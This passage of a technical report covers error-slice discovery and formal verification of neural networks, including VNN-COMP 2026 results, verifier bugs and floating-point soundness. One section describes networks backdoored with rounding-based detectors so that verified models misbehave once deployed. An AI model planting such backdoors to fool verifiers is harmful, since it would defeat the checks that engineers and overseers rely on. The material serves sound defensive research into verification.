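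Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built this check into a procedure called JANUS and tried it on answers from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set. JANUS then makes decoys by shuffling the properties' yes and no values among the discovery questions. The decoys show how large a difference in error rate can arise by chance. If there are 40 properties and 100 decoys, and two decoys exceed some threshold, an average of about 0.8 real properties should exceed it by chance. If ten do, the estimated share of false findings is 8 percent, below the paper's limit of 10 percent. For each property that passes, the error rates of held-out questions with and without it must also differ by at least 10 points, in the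 same direction as in the discovery set.

They first tried questions in which the model had to follow links between tables. Its error rate was 65 percent when the answer needed three lookups and 7.5 percent when it needed one, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. It confirmed nothing on two public collections of questions. In a separate analysis of one of these, LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one of the 20 passed a decoy check, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions. (The property had appeared to make errors less common.)

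SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of properties, reported a group of LongBench questions with a 93 percent error rate, compared with 51 percent overall. The group's high error rate may be real, but SliceLine picked the group for that rate, so the same data can't confirm it.

JANUS can confirm false patterns and miss real ones. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, it still confirmed at least one property in 8.5 percent of LongBench runs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, did so in 1.4 percent of runs with the same held-out check. This procedure ranks the L properties from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance), finds the last rank r whose p-value is at most q × r/L, with q set to 0.10 here, and keeps every property up to that rank. In simulations with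 one real pattern, JANUS confirmed a difference of 15 points less than 10 percent of the time, and it needed a difference of 36 to 47 points to succeed in about 80 percent of runs. Because each audit has only 115 to 160 questions, JANUS can report "no confirmed slices" even when a large difference exists.

### Whether descriptions hold on new data

A group can pass a held-out test even if its description is inaccurate. The test checks the images the program selects for the group, but a person reading the description may picture different ones.

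Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, checked Domino's descriptions on new images. They ran two versions of Domino on six ImageNet categories, such as banana and broom, and got 30 descriptions from each. Some descriptions were nonsensical or left out the category, like "a photo of setup by banana". These made up 61.6 percent of the descriptions from one version and 33.3 percent from the other. For each remaining description, they searched a collection of five billion web images and labelled the first 50 that matched.

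On these images, a strong classifier failed 8.6 percent of the time with one version of Domino's descriptions and 7.3 percent with the other's. Gao and colleagues consider these rates close to the baselines, which were 11.5 percent on ImageNet's own images and 1.3 percent with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". However, the ImageNet baseline uses a different definition of failure. The rates were well above the baseline for plain descriptions, so Domino's descriptions did point towards harder images, but they were far from reliable. For example, the classifier failed on only 10 percent of new images for the clear description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

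Descriptions from people using AdaVision, the researchers' own interactive tool, had an average failure rate of 28.5 percent. AdaVision users see how the classifier does on new images while they are still writing a description, so they can drop it if the classifier doesn't fail often on images that match. They had also searched the same web collection that supplied the test images (though not the same images), which gave them an advantage over Domino.

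Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) studied whether people who look at slices can predict failures. They trained a network to detect objects such as trains and broccoli in photographs. Fifteen computer science students then looked at groups of 20 images, chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from the network's errors, and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. The researchers looked for up to 40 images that matched each of the 180 guesses, and found enough to check 136. They counted a guess as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on all images of that object.

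By this measure, 73 percent of guesses based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Slices can therefore help people predict failures, but these results may be somewhat too favorable because the matching images seem to have come from the same pool that the tools had searched.

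Participants could not tell from a slice how far to trust their guess. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a guess, it was correct 60 percent of the time, almost the same as the 61 percent for all guesses from the two tools. This can happen because tools that look for errors leave out most of the correctly labelled inputs that fit a guess. For example, someone who sees a sample of the small network's errors might describe them as "x2 between 0.1 and 0.5". That fits 80 percent of the errors, but the network errs on only 6 percent of the inputs that match.

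Participants also disagreed with each other. Three people described each slice, and for the slices from the two tools, all three gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time and three different ones 30 percent of the time. Automatic descriptions can be inaccurate too. In the X-ray experiment with wrong labels, the program's groups were consistently described with the distinctive word "portable", but the wrong labels were in the front-view X-rays, which portable machines often produce. An engineer who collected more portable X-rays would get a related group, but not the one with the wrong labels.

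### Groups missing from the data

No search can find a group that is absent from the labelled data. If all the labelled inputs for the small network have x1 below 0.9, there are no errors to group. A group that makes up one in a thousand inputs is missing from 37 percent of random samples of 1,000, and the other samples usually contain only one or two of its members. JANUS can also miss groups because it tests only the properties that somebody has put on the list.

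AdaVision avoids part of this problem by searching beyond the test set. A user types a description and labels some of the images the tool retrieves, and the tool searches for more images similar to the failures. A language model suggests further descriptions to try. Participants using AdaVision found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Over a 15- to 20-minute session, they found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a plain search of the same image collection.

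When Gao and colleagues retrained an image classifier on 600 images from 30 of the groups found this way, its accuracy on new images from those groups rose from 72.6 to 91.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The groups therefore captured failures beyond the images people had looked at. But the method needs a large collection of relevant images and a search tool that can match images to the descriptions. Gao and colleagues warn that the web collection may not suit medical or satellite images, and that the search gets worse as descriptions become more complex.

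## What current verification tools certify in practice

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has collected, whereas slice discovery can't find a group that is missing from the labelled data. To get a proof, an engineer needs a network that a tool can analyse with the available time and memory. The deployed program must also compute what the tool analysed, and the tool must be free of bugs. The annual verification competition provides most of the public evidence on which networks tools can handle, and some evidence on the tools' bugs.

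### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools competed on 30 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026. The year before, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit, and the limits within one benchmark are meant to total at most six hours. For example, a query about a sentence classifier had a limit of 20 seconds, and one about an aircraft collision-avoidance network had a limit of 116 seconds.

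The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor. Teams also set their own tools' parameters. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the extended track otherwise. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

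The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds and branch and bound described earlier. It scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the regular track and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the regular benchmarks, using the network sizes that Ladner and colleagues list:

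| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000-76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9-1.8 million | 2,700-12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
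| Photographs, 100 categories | 2.5-3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, but only the top two tools proved anything about the quadrotor controller, which has 275 parameters. Much of the difference comes from the properties being checked. Those for VGGNet-16 concern small changes to the pixels of one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel. The quadrotor properties cover whole rings of possible aircraft states, so more of the network's units can switch on or off within the region.

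Image classifiers remain the hardest group. On six image-classifier benchmarks, the winner correctly settled 686 of 885 queries, or 78 percent, compared with 94 percent for the whole regular track. Those six benchmarks account for 199 of the 209 queries it didn't settle correctly.

### Why the totals aren't success rates

The competition's designers chose its queries to separate good tools from weak ones, so its results don't show that a leading tool will settle about 94 percent of an engineer's own queries.

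With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 95 percent of 60,000 queries about the six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers whose certified accuracy appeared in an earlier section. The 2,994 queries that timed out took almost 35 days of computing. The competition included 60 of the 60,000 queries. For each network, the designer picked two that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. The winner settled 63 percent of these, with an average limit of six minutes. The networks and the tool's basic method were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of queries and the shorter limit.

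Other designers filtered their queries in different ways. For photographs with 100 categories, they removed images for which the basic CROWN bounds already gave a proof. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found a counterexample. A power-grid benchmark uses input changes and error limits chosen so that a simple attack fails. In another benchmark, a program rewrites each network from earlier competition queries so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units.

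This filtering also affects the comparison with SuperSimple, a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen built to show what simple methods can do. It runs a projected gradient attack, then tries CROWN bounds and the improved α-CROWN bounds, and answers "unknown" if neither step settles the query. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. The more complicated tool's advantage is therefore mostly in proving properties that hold.

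But 662 of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from the sentence classifiers, where it found every one that the winner did. On all the other benchmarks together it found 345, or 66 percent of the winner's 520. It proved few properties partly because of the filtering. It proved nothing about the photographs with 100 categories, from which the designers had removed the queries it could most easily have proved. On a malware benchmark, it proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121. On an engineer's ordinary, unfiltered set of queries, SuperSimple could do much better than 27 percent.

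Competition results may overstate what the tools achieve in ordinary use, because expert teams can tune them to each type of benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions. NeuralSAT finished fourth, and its developers say they did no tuning. A company without a verification specialist might get results closer to an untuned tool's than to the winner's.

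A settled query may also cover very little. Each query about the two vision transformers allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, which is one brightness level. The networks label only 60 and 62 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly. Their designers made them unusually small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts of a transformer that relate different areas of the image to each other), so that tools might be able to settle the queries. Even so, the winning tool left 77 of the 200 queries unsettled.

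### Memory as a limit

More time doesn't help if the calculation doesn't fit in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. The layer's weights take up about 4 GB, but computing CROWN bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 GB, more than the competition winner's graphics processor can hold.

Splitting both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds between two processors halved the memory used on each to 13.5 GB, but it badly loosened the bounds of deeper networks. A second method splits only the weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. It produces exactly the same bounds as a single processor and lowered peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to obtain a complete proof for the larger of the two networks that sort photographs into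 100 categories.

The memory saving is smaller during branch and bound, where it matters most, because the slopes that α-CROWN adjusts for each unit take up more memory than the weights, and neither method was designed to split them. Today's language models are far beyond this range. The Llama model behind one of the guardrail classifiers in an earlier section has 8 billion parameters, nearly sixty times as many as VGGNet-16, and Kezins and colleagues verified only its last layer.

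### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. The competition can catch a false proof mainly when another tool produces a valid counterexample or when the designers already know the answer to the query.

One benchmark takes the second approach with the 3-SAT problem, which Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-complete. Its designer generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without one, each with 2 to 100 variables, and translated them into networks. Four tools, including the top two, answered all 100 queries correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties for incorrect results, and a tool called CORA received one.

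Over the whole regular track, Ladner and colleagues count the following incorrect results:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| Act | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| The other five tools | 0 |

These counts combine two different mistakes. A tool may claim to prove a property that is false, which could lead an engineer to deploy a network with an error she believes she has excluded. Or it may report a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, which wastes her time but doesn't give her false confidence. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output, so its 955 penalties are weak evidence that Agate proves false properties. The combined counts don't show how many of the other tools' mistakes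 were false proofs.

A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, runs the network on many inputs, searches from the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones, and answers "unsatisfiable" if no violation fits within the range of outputs it has found. If the search misses an extreme output, the range is too narrow and the answer can be false. The tool's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got credit for 204 proofs, and only two of its answers in the regular track were marked incorrect.

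The vision transformer benchmark has a similar problem. Act, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have done as well as Act. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal an unsound verifier. Act may still have a better method for these networks.

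### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench, another of the competition's benchmarks, addresses this weakness with networks and specifications built to have known counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a tool reports such a property as proved, the known counterexample shows that the result is wrong, even if no other tool finds it.

The small network shows why the counterexample has to be hard to find. In the ball around (0.88, 0.30), the gradient attack from the centre ended in the wrong corner and found no error. If a faulty verifier ran that attack and then reported the property as proved, repeating the attack would not expose the fault, but checking the known error at (0.96, 0.26) would.

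The planted counterexamples were hard to find. SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while the winner found 45 in the 60 queries and Vibecheck found 39. SuperSimple wasn't penalised, because it proved 11 properties correctly and gave no answer for the rest. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, and the winner received one, its only penalty in the regular track. Five tools, including NeuralSAT and the winner, each proved 14 properties.

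A verifier could get a perfect result on SoundnessBench and still have bugs, because the benchmark is a test set. Its networks are small and use only common layer types, so it would not reveal a bug in the verifier's code for other layer types.

### When rounding decides the answer

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that the deployed program violates. The proofs in this report treat inputs, weights and sums as real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order in which a program adds numbers.

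For this reason, two programs that implement the small network's formula can label the same input differently. The input (0.7, 0.3) lies exactly on the border and should be positive. The second hidden unit is off, so g = x1 + x2 - 1. In the common 64-bit format, adding 0.7 and 0.3 first gives exactly 1, so g is 0 and the label is positive. If the program subtracts 1 from 0.7 first and then adds 0.3, g is about -5.6 × 10^-17 and the label is negative.

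Rounding used to cause contradictions in the competition too, because earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small fixed tolerance. In the ball around (0.85, 0.5) with epsilon = 0.1083, the smallest value of g is 0.65 - 6 × 0.1083 = 0.0002, so the network labels the whole ball positive and a proof of this is correct. If a rule allows each input to exceed its limits by 0.0001, a tool can return (0.9584, 0.3916), where g is -0.0004, and both the proof and this counterexample would count as correct.

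Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is fully valid and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against other tools.

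Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. With epsilon = 0.10832, the smallest g in the ball is 0.00008. A tool that proves the property gets ten points, and so does a tool that returns the corner of the ball as a counterexample. Something like this seems to have happened in the extended track, on a benchmark of 50 queries about cruise control. The winner proved 34 and found counterexamples for the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each contradicted the winner on at least one query, yet no tool received a penalty.

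Such tiny differences don't matter for most proofs. On the box with x1 from 0.75 to 0.95 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, g is at least 0.05, and the ordinary rounding error in so small a calculation is far smaller than that. Rounding differences cause problems when the margin is very small, errors build up in a large network, or someone designs a network to amplify them.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

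In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks of the last kind and distinguished theoretical from practical soundness. Most research aims for theoretical soundness, which requires a verifier's bounds to contain the outputs the network would have in exact arithmetic. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed program can produce, including the effects of rounding.

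Their attack uses a unit that detects how the computer calculates. The simplest version computes

d = 2^24 + 1 - 2^24.

In exact arithmetic and in a 64-bit program, d is 1. The 32-bit format can't represent 2^24 + 1, so a 32-bit program rounds it to 2^24 and gets d = 0. An attacker could change the small network's output from g to g + 10(d - 1). In exact arithmetic, the added term is zero, so the proof that the network labels every input in the square positive still holds. In a 32-bit program, the term is -10, and the network labels every input in the square negative.

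Szász and colleagues added such detectors to a digit classifier with 98.11 percent accuracy, which dropped to 0.11 percent when a detector was triggered. They built two networks that respond to the precision of the numbers and three that respond to the order in which the program adds them. One of the order detectors adds 512 small numbers that sum to 2, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. In that order the result is 2. If the large number comes early, the small numbers after it are lost to rounding and the result is 0.

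The order of addition depends on details that few users think about, such as the software library, the type of processor and the batch size (the number of images processed together). The researchers ran the three order-sensitive networks in all eight combinations of two libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the first network's accuracy was 0.11 percent at a batch size of one and 98.11 percent at a batch size of ten. The second network failed in only one of the eight settings, and the third in none.

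Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to ten verifier set-ups, using the first 100 test images. A set-up passed only if it certified none of the images, because every certificate would be false wherever the detector is triggered. None passed for the precision detector or the third order detector, four passed for the second order detector, and all ten passed for the first order detector. They attribute some of the passes to luck, because the bounds happened to be wide enough or the verifier added numbers in an order that revealed the detector.

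In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside the verifier's own solver. In the new tests, their network still fooled three of the set-ups, all of which use such a solver or another form of optimisation. Jia and Rinard's attack, also from 2021, worked when the verifier and the deployed program used different precision. The order detectors work without either weakness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help against them, because it would describe the exact network more faithfully but still not the deployed one.

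Somebody deliberately put a backdoor in each of these networks, so the results don't show that ordinary networks fail this way. The third order detector was never triggered in practice. The danger is greatest when a company gets a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust and relies on a verifier to check it. The attacker also has to know something about the computer the network will run on.

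Szász and colleagues describe when a practically sound verifier would be possible, though they don't offer one. If the deployed program always adds in the same order, a verifier can calculate its interval bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, and the bounds will contain the program's output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a rounding error that engineers can bound.

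In 2025, the developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, wrote that it maintains floating-point soundness. In 2026 they made this claim only for ordinary processors, but PyRAT, like most of the leading tools, now gets much of its speed from graphics processors.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. To check a proof, a user needs the verifier to record why no counterexample exists, in a form that a much simpler program can verify step by step.

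The proof for the box with x1 from 0.75 to 0.95 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6 could consist of one split and a short calculation for each half:

- If x1 is at most 0.9, then g = x1 + x2 - 1. Adding the limits x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.4 gives g ≥ 0.15.
- If x1 is at least 0.9, then g = x2 - 5\*x1 + 4.4. Adding x2 ≥ 0.4 to five times the limit -x1 ≥ -0.95 gives g ≥ 0.05.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole box, that the formula for g is right in each, and that the sums are correct. It doesn't need information about how the verifier chose the split or found the number five. A bug in the verifier's search could produce an invalid proof, but the checker would reject it. The engineer would have to trust only the checker, which can be short enough for people to examine line by line.

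The main drawback of these proofs is their size. Every split adds a final case, and each case needs its own calculation. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits on the rule about distant, slow aircraft, so the proofs would contain about as many cases, each with multipliers for many constraints. The checker must also avoid rounding errors, for example by using exact fractions, which is slower than floating-point arithmetic on a graphics processor. Some true properties may have no short proof, for the reasons given with the NP-completeness result.

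Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers as a long-term goal, but the 2026 rules didn't require them. Requiring them would end credit for guesses like SobolBox's. Until then, users can run checks that take less computation. Act, for instance, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its own computed bounds, which can reveal a wrong bound but can't prove that a bound is correct. If a verifier claimed that g is at least 0.1 on the box above, a single run at (0.95, 0.4), where g is 0.05, would disprove the claim.

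A checked proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, unless the proof also models the deployed program's rounding. Proof checking protects against bugs in the verifier, but by itself it does not solve the problem found by Szász and colleagues.

### Proofs and tests in engineering practice

The satellite fault detector from an earlier section shows how little of a system a proof may cover. The detector uses measurements of a reaction wheel's speed and friction. It looks for sudden changes in friction, sorts them into two histograms, and classifies the wheel using fixed thresholds and two networks of ten hidden units each. Longuet and colleagues could verify the networks completely, but not the whole algorithm, because it was not designed with verification in mind.

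The satellite experts worry about disturbances to the measurements from which the networks' input histograms are made. These include random noise, missing values, slow drift and a change of scale. A proof about a range of histograms covers such a disturbance only if the resulting histogram falls within that range. The proof does not cover the steps that turn measurements into histograms, so engineers have to analyse or test those steps separately.

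Tests of the whole algorithm also measured its error rates, which the proofs did not. On validation data, the algorithm detected 99.6 percent of the anomalies, and 97.1 percent of its alarms were real anomalies. It was less reliable at judging urgency. For one type of anomaly, which one of the two networks grades, it rated 19.2 percent of the medium-urgency cases as having the highest urgency.

Aviation companies have a practical reason to want proofs, because they need approval from certification authorities. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied a competition benchmark to draw verification researchers' attention to its needs. The company describes assessing correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. The benchmark's three networks predict how long an aircraft component will last, so they output a number rather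 than a label.

The company's queries are more specific than those that test a ball around an image. Some let between 2 and 16 sensor values vary by 5 to 40 percent and limit how far the prediction may move. Others shift values by 5 to 20 percent and check that the prediction moves in the right direction. A third group requires the prediction to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs are within their own stated ranges. The first two groups start from points in a test data set, so the proofs depend on which points the engineers selected.

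Seven tools settled all 62 of these queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. For networks of this size, with up to 262,000 parameters, the engineers' main difficulty is now deciding which properties matter and whether each counterexample shows a real defect or an overly strict specification.

The written rules for such evidence are recent and partly unfinished. The European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in 2023. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. When Longuet and colleagues wrote in 2025, working groups of two aviation bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, were still drafting a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft calls local robustness "stability", which is a better name because it doesn't suggest that the stable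 label is correct.

An engineer who includes a certificate in the evidence for a system therefore has to write down exactly what it covers. For the small network and the box used above, the certificate states that:

- the network with these particular weights,
- calculated in exact arithmetic,
- has g ≥ 0, and so answers "positive", for every input with x1 from 0.75 to 0.95 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6.

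It leaves out:

- whether "positive" is the right answer, which here follows from the reference rule because x1 + x2 is at least 1.15;
- every input outside the box, including the entire error triangle;
- how often the inputs in use fall inside the box;
- whether sensors and earlier processing steps deliver the correct x1 and x2;
- whether the deployed program's precision and order of operations can change the label;
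- whether the verifier has a bug, unless a separate program has checked the proof.
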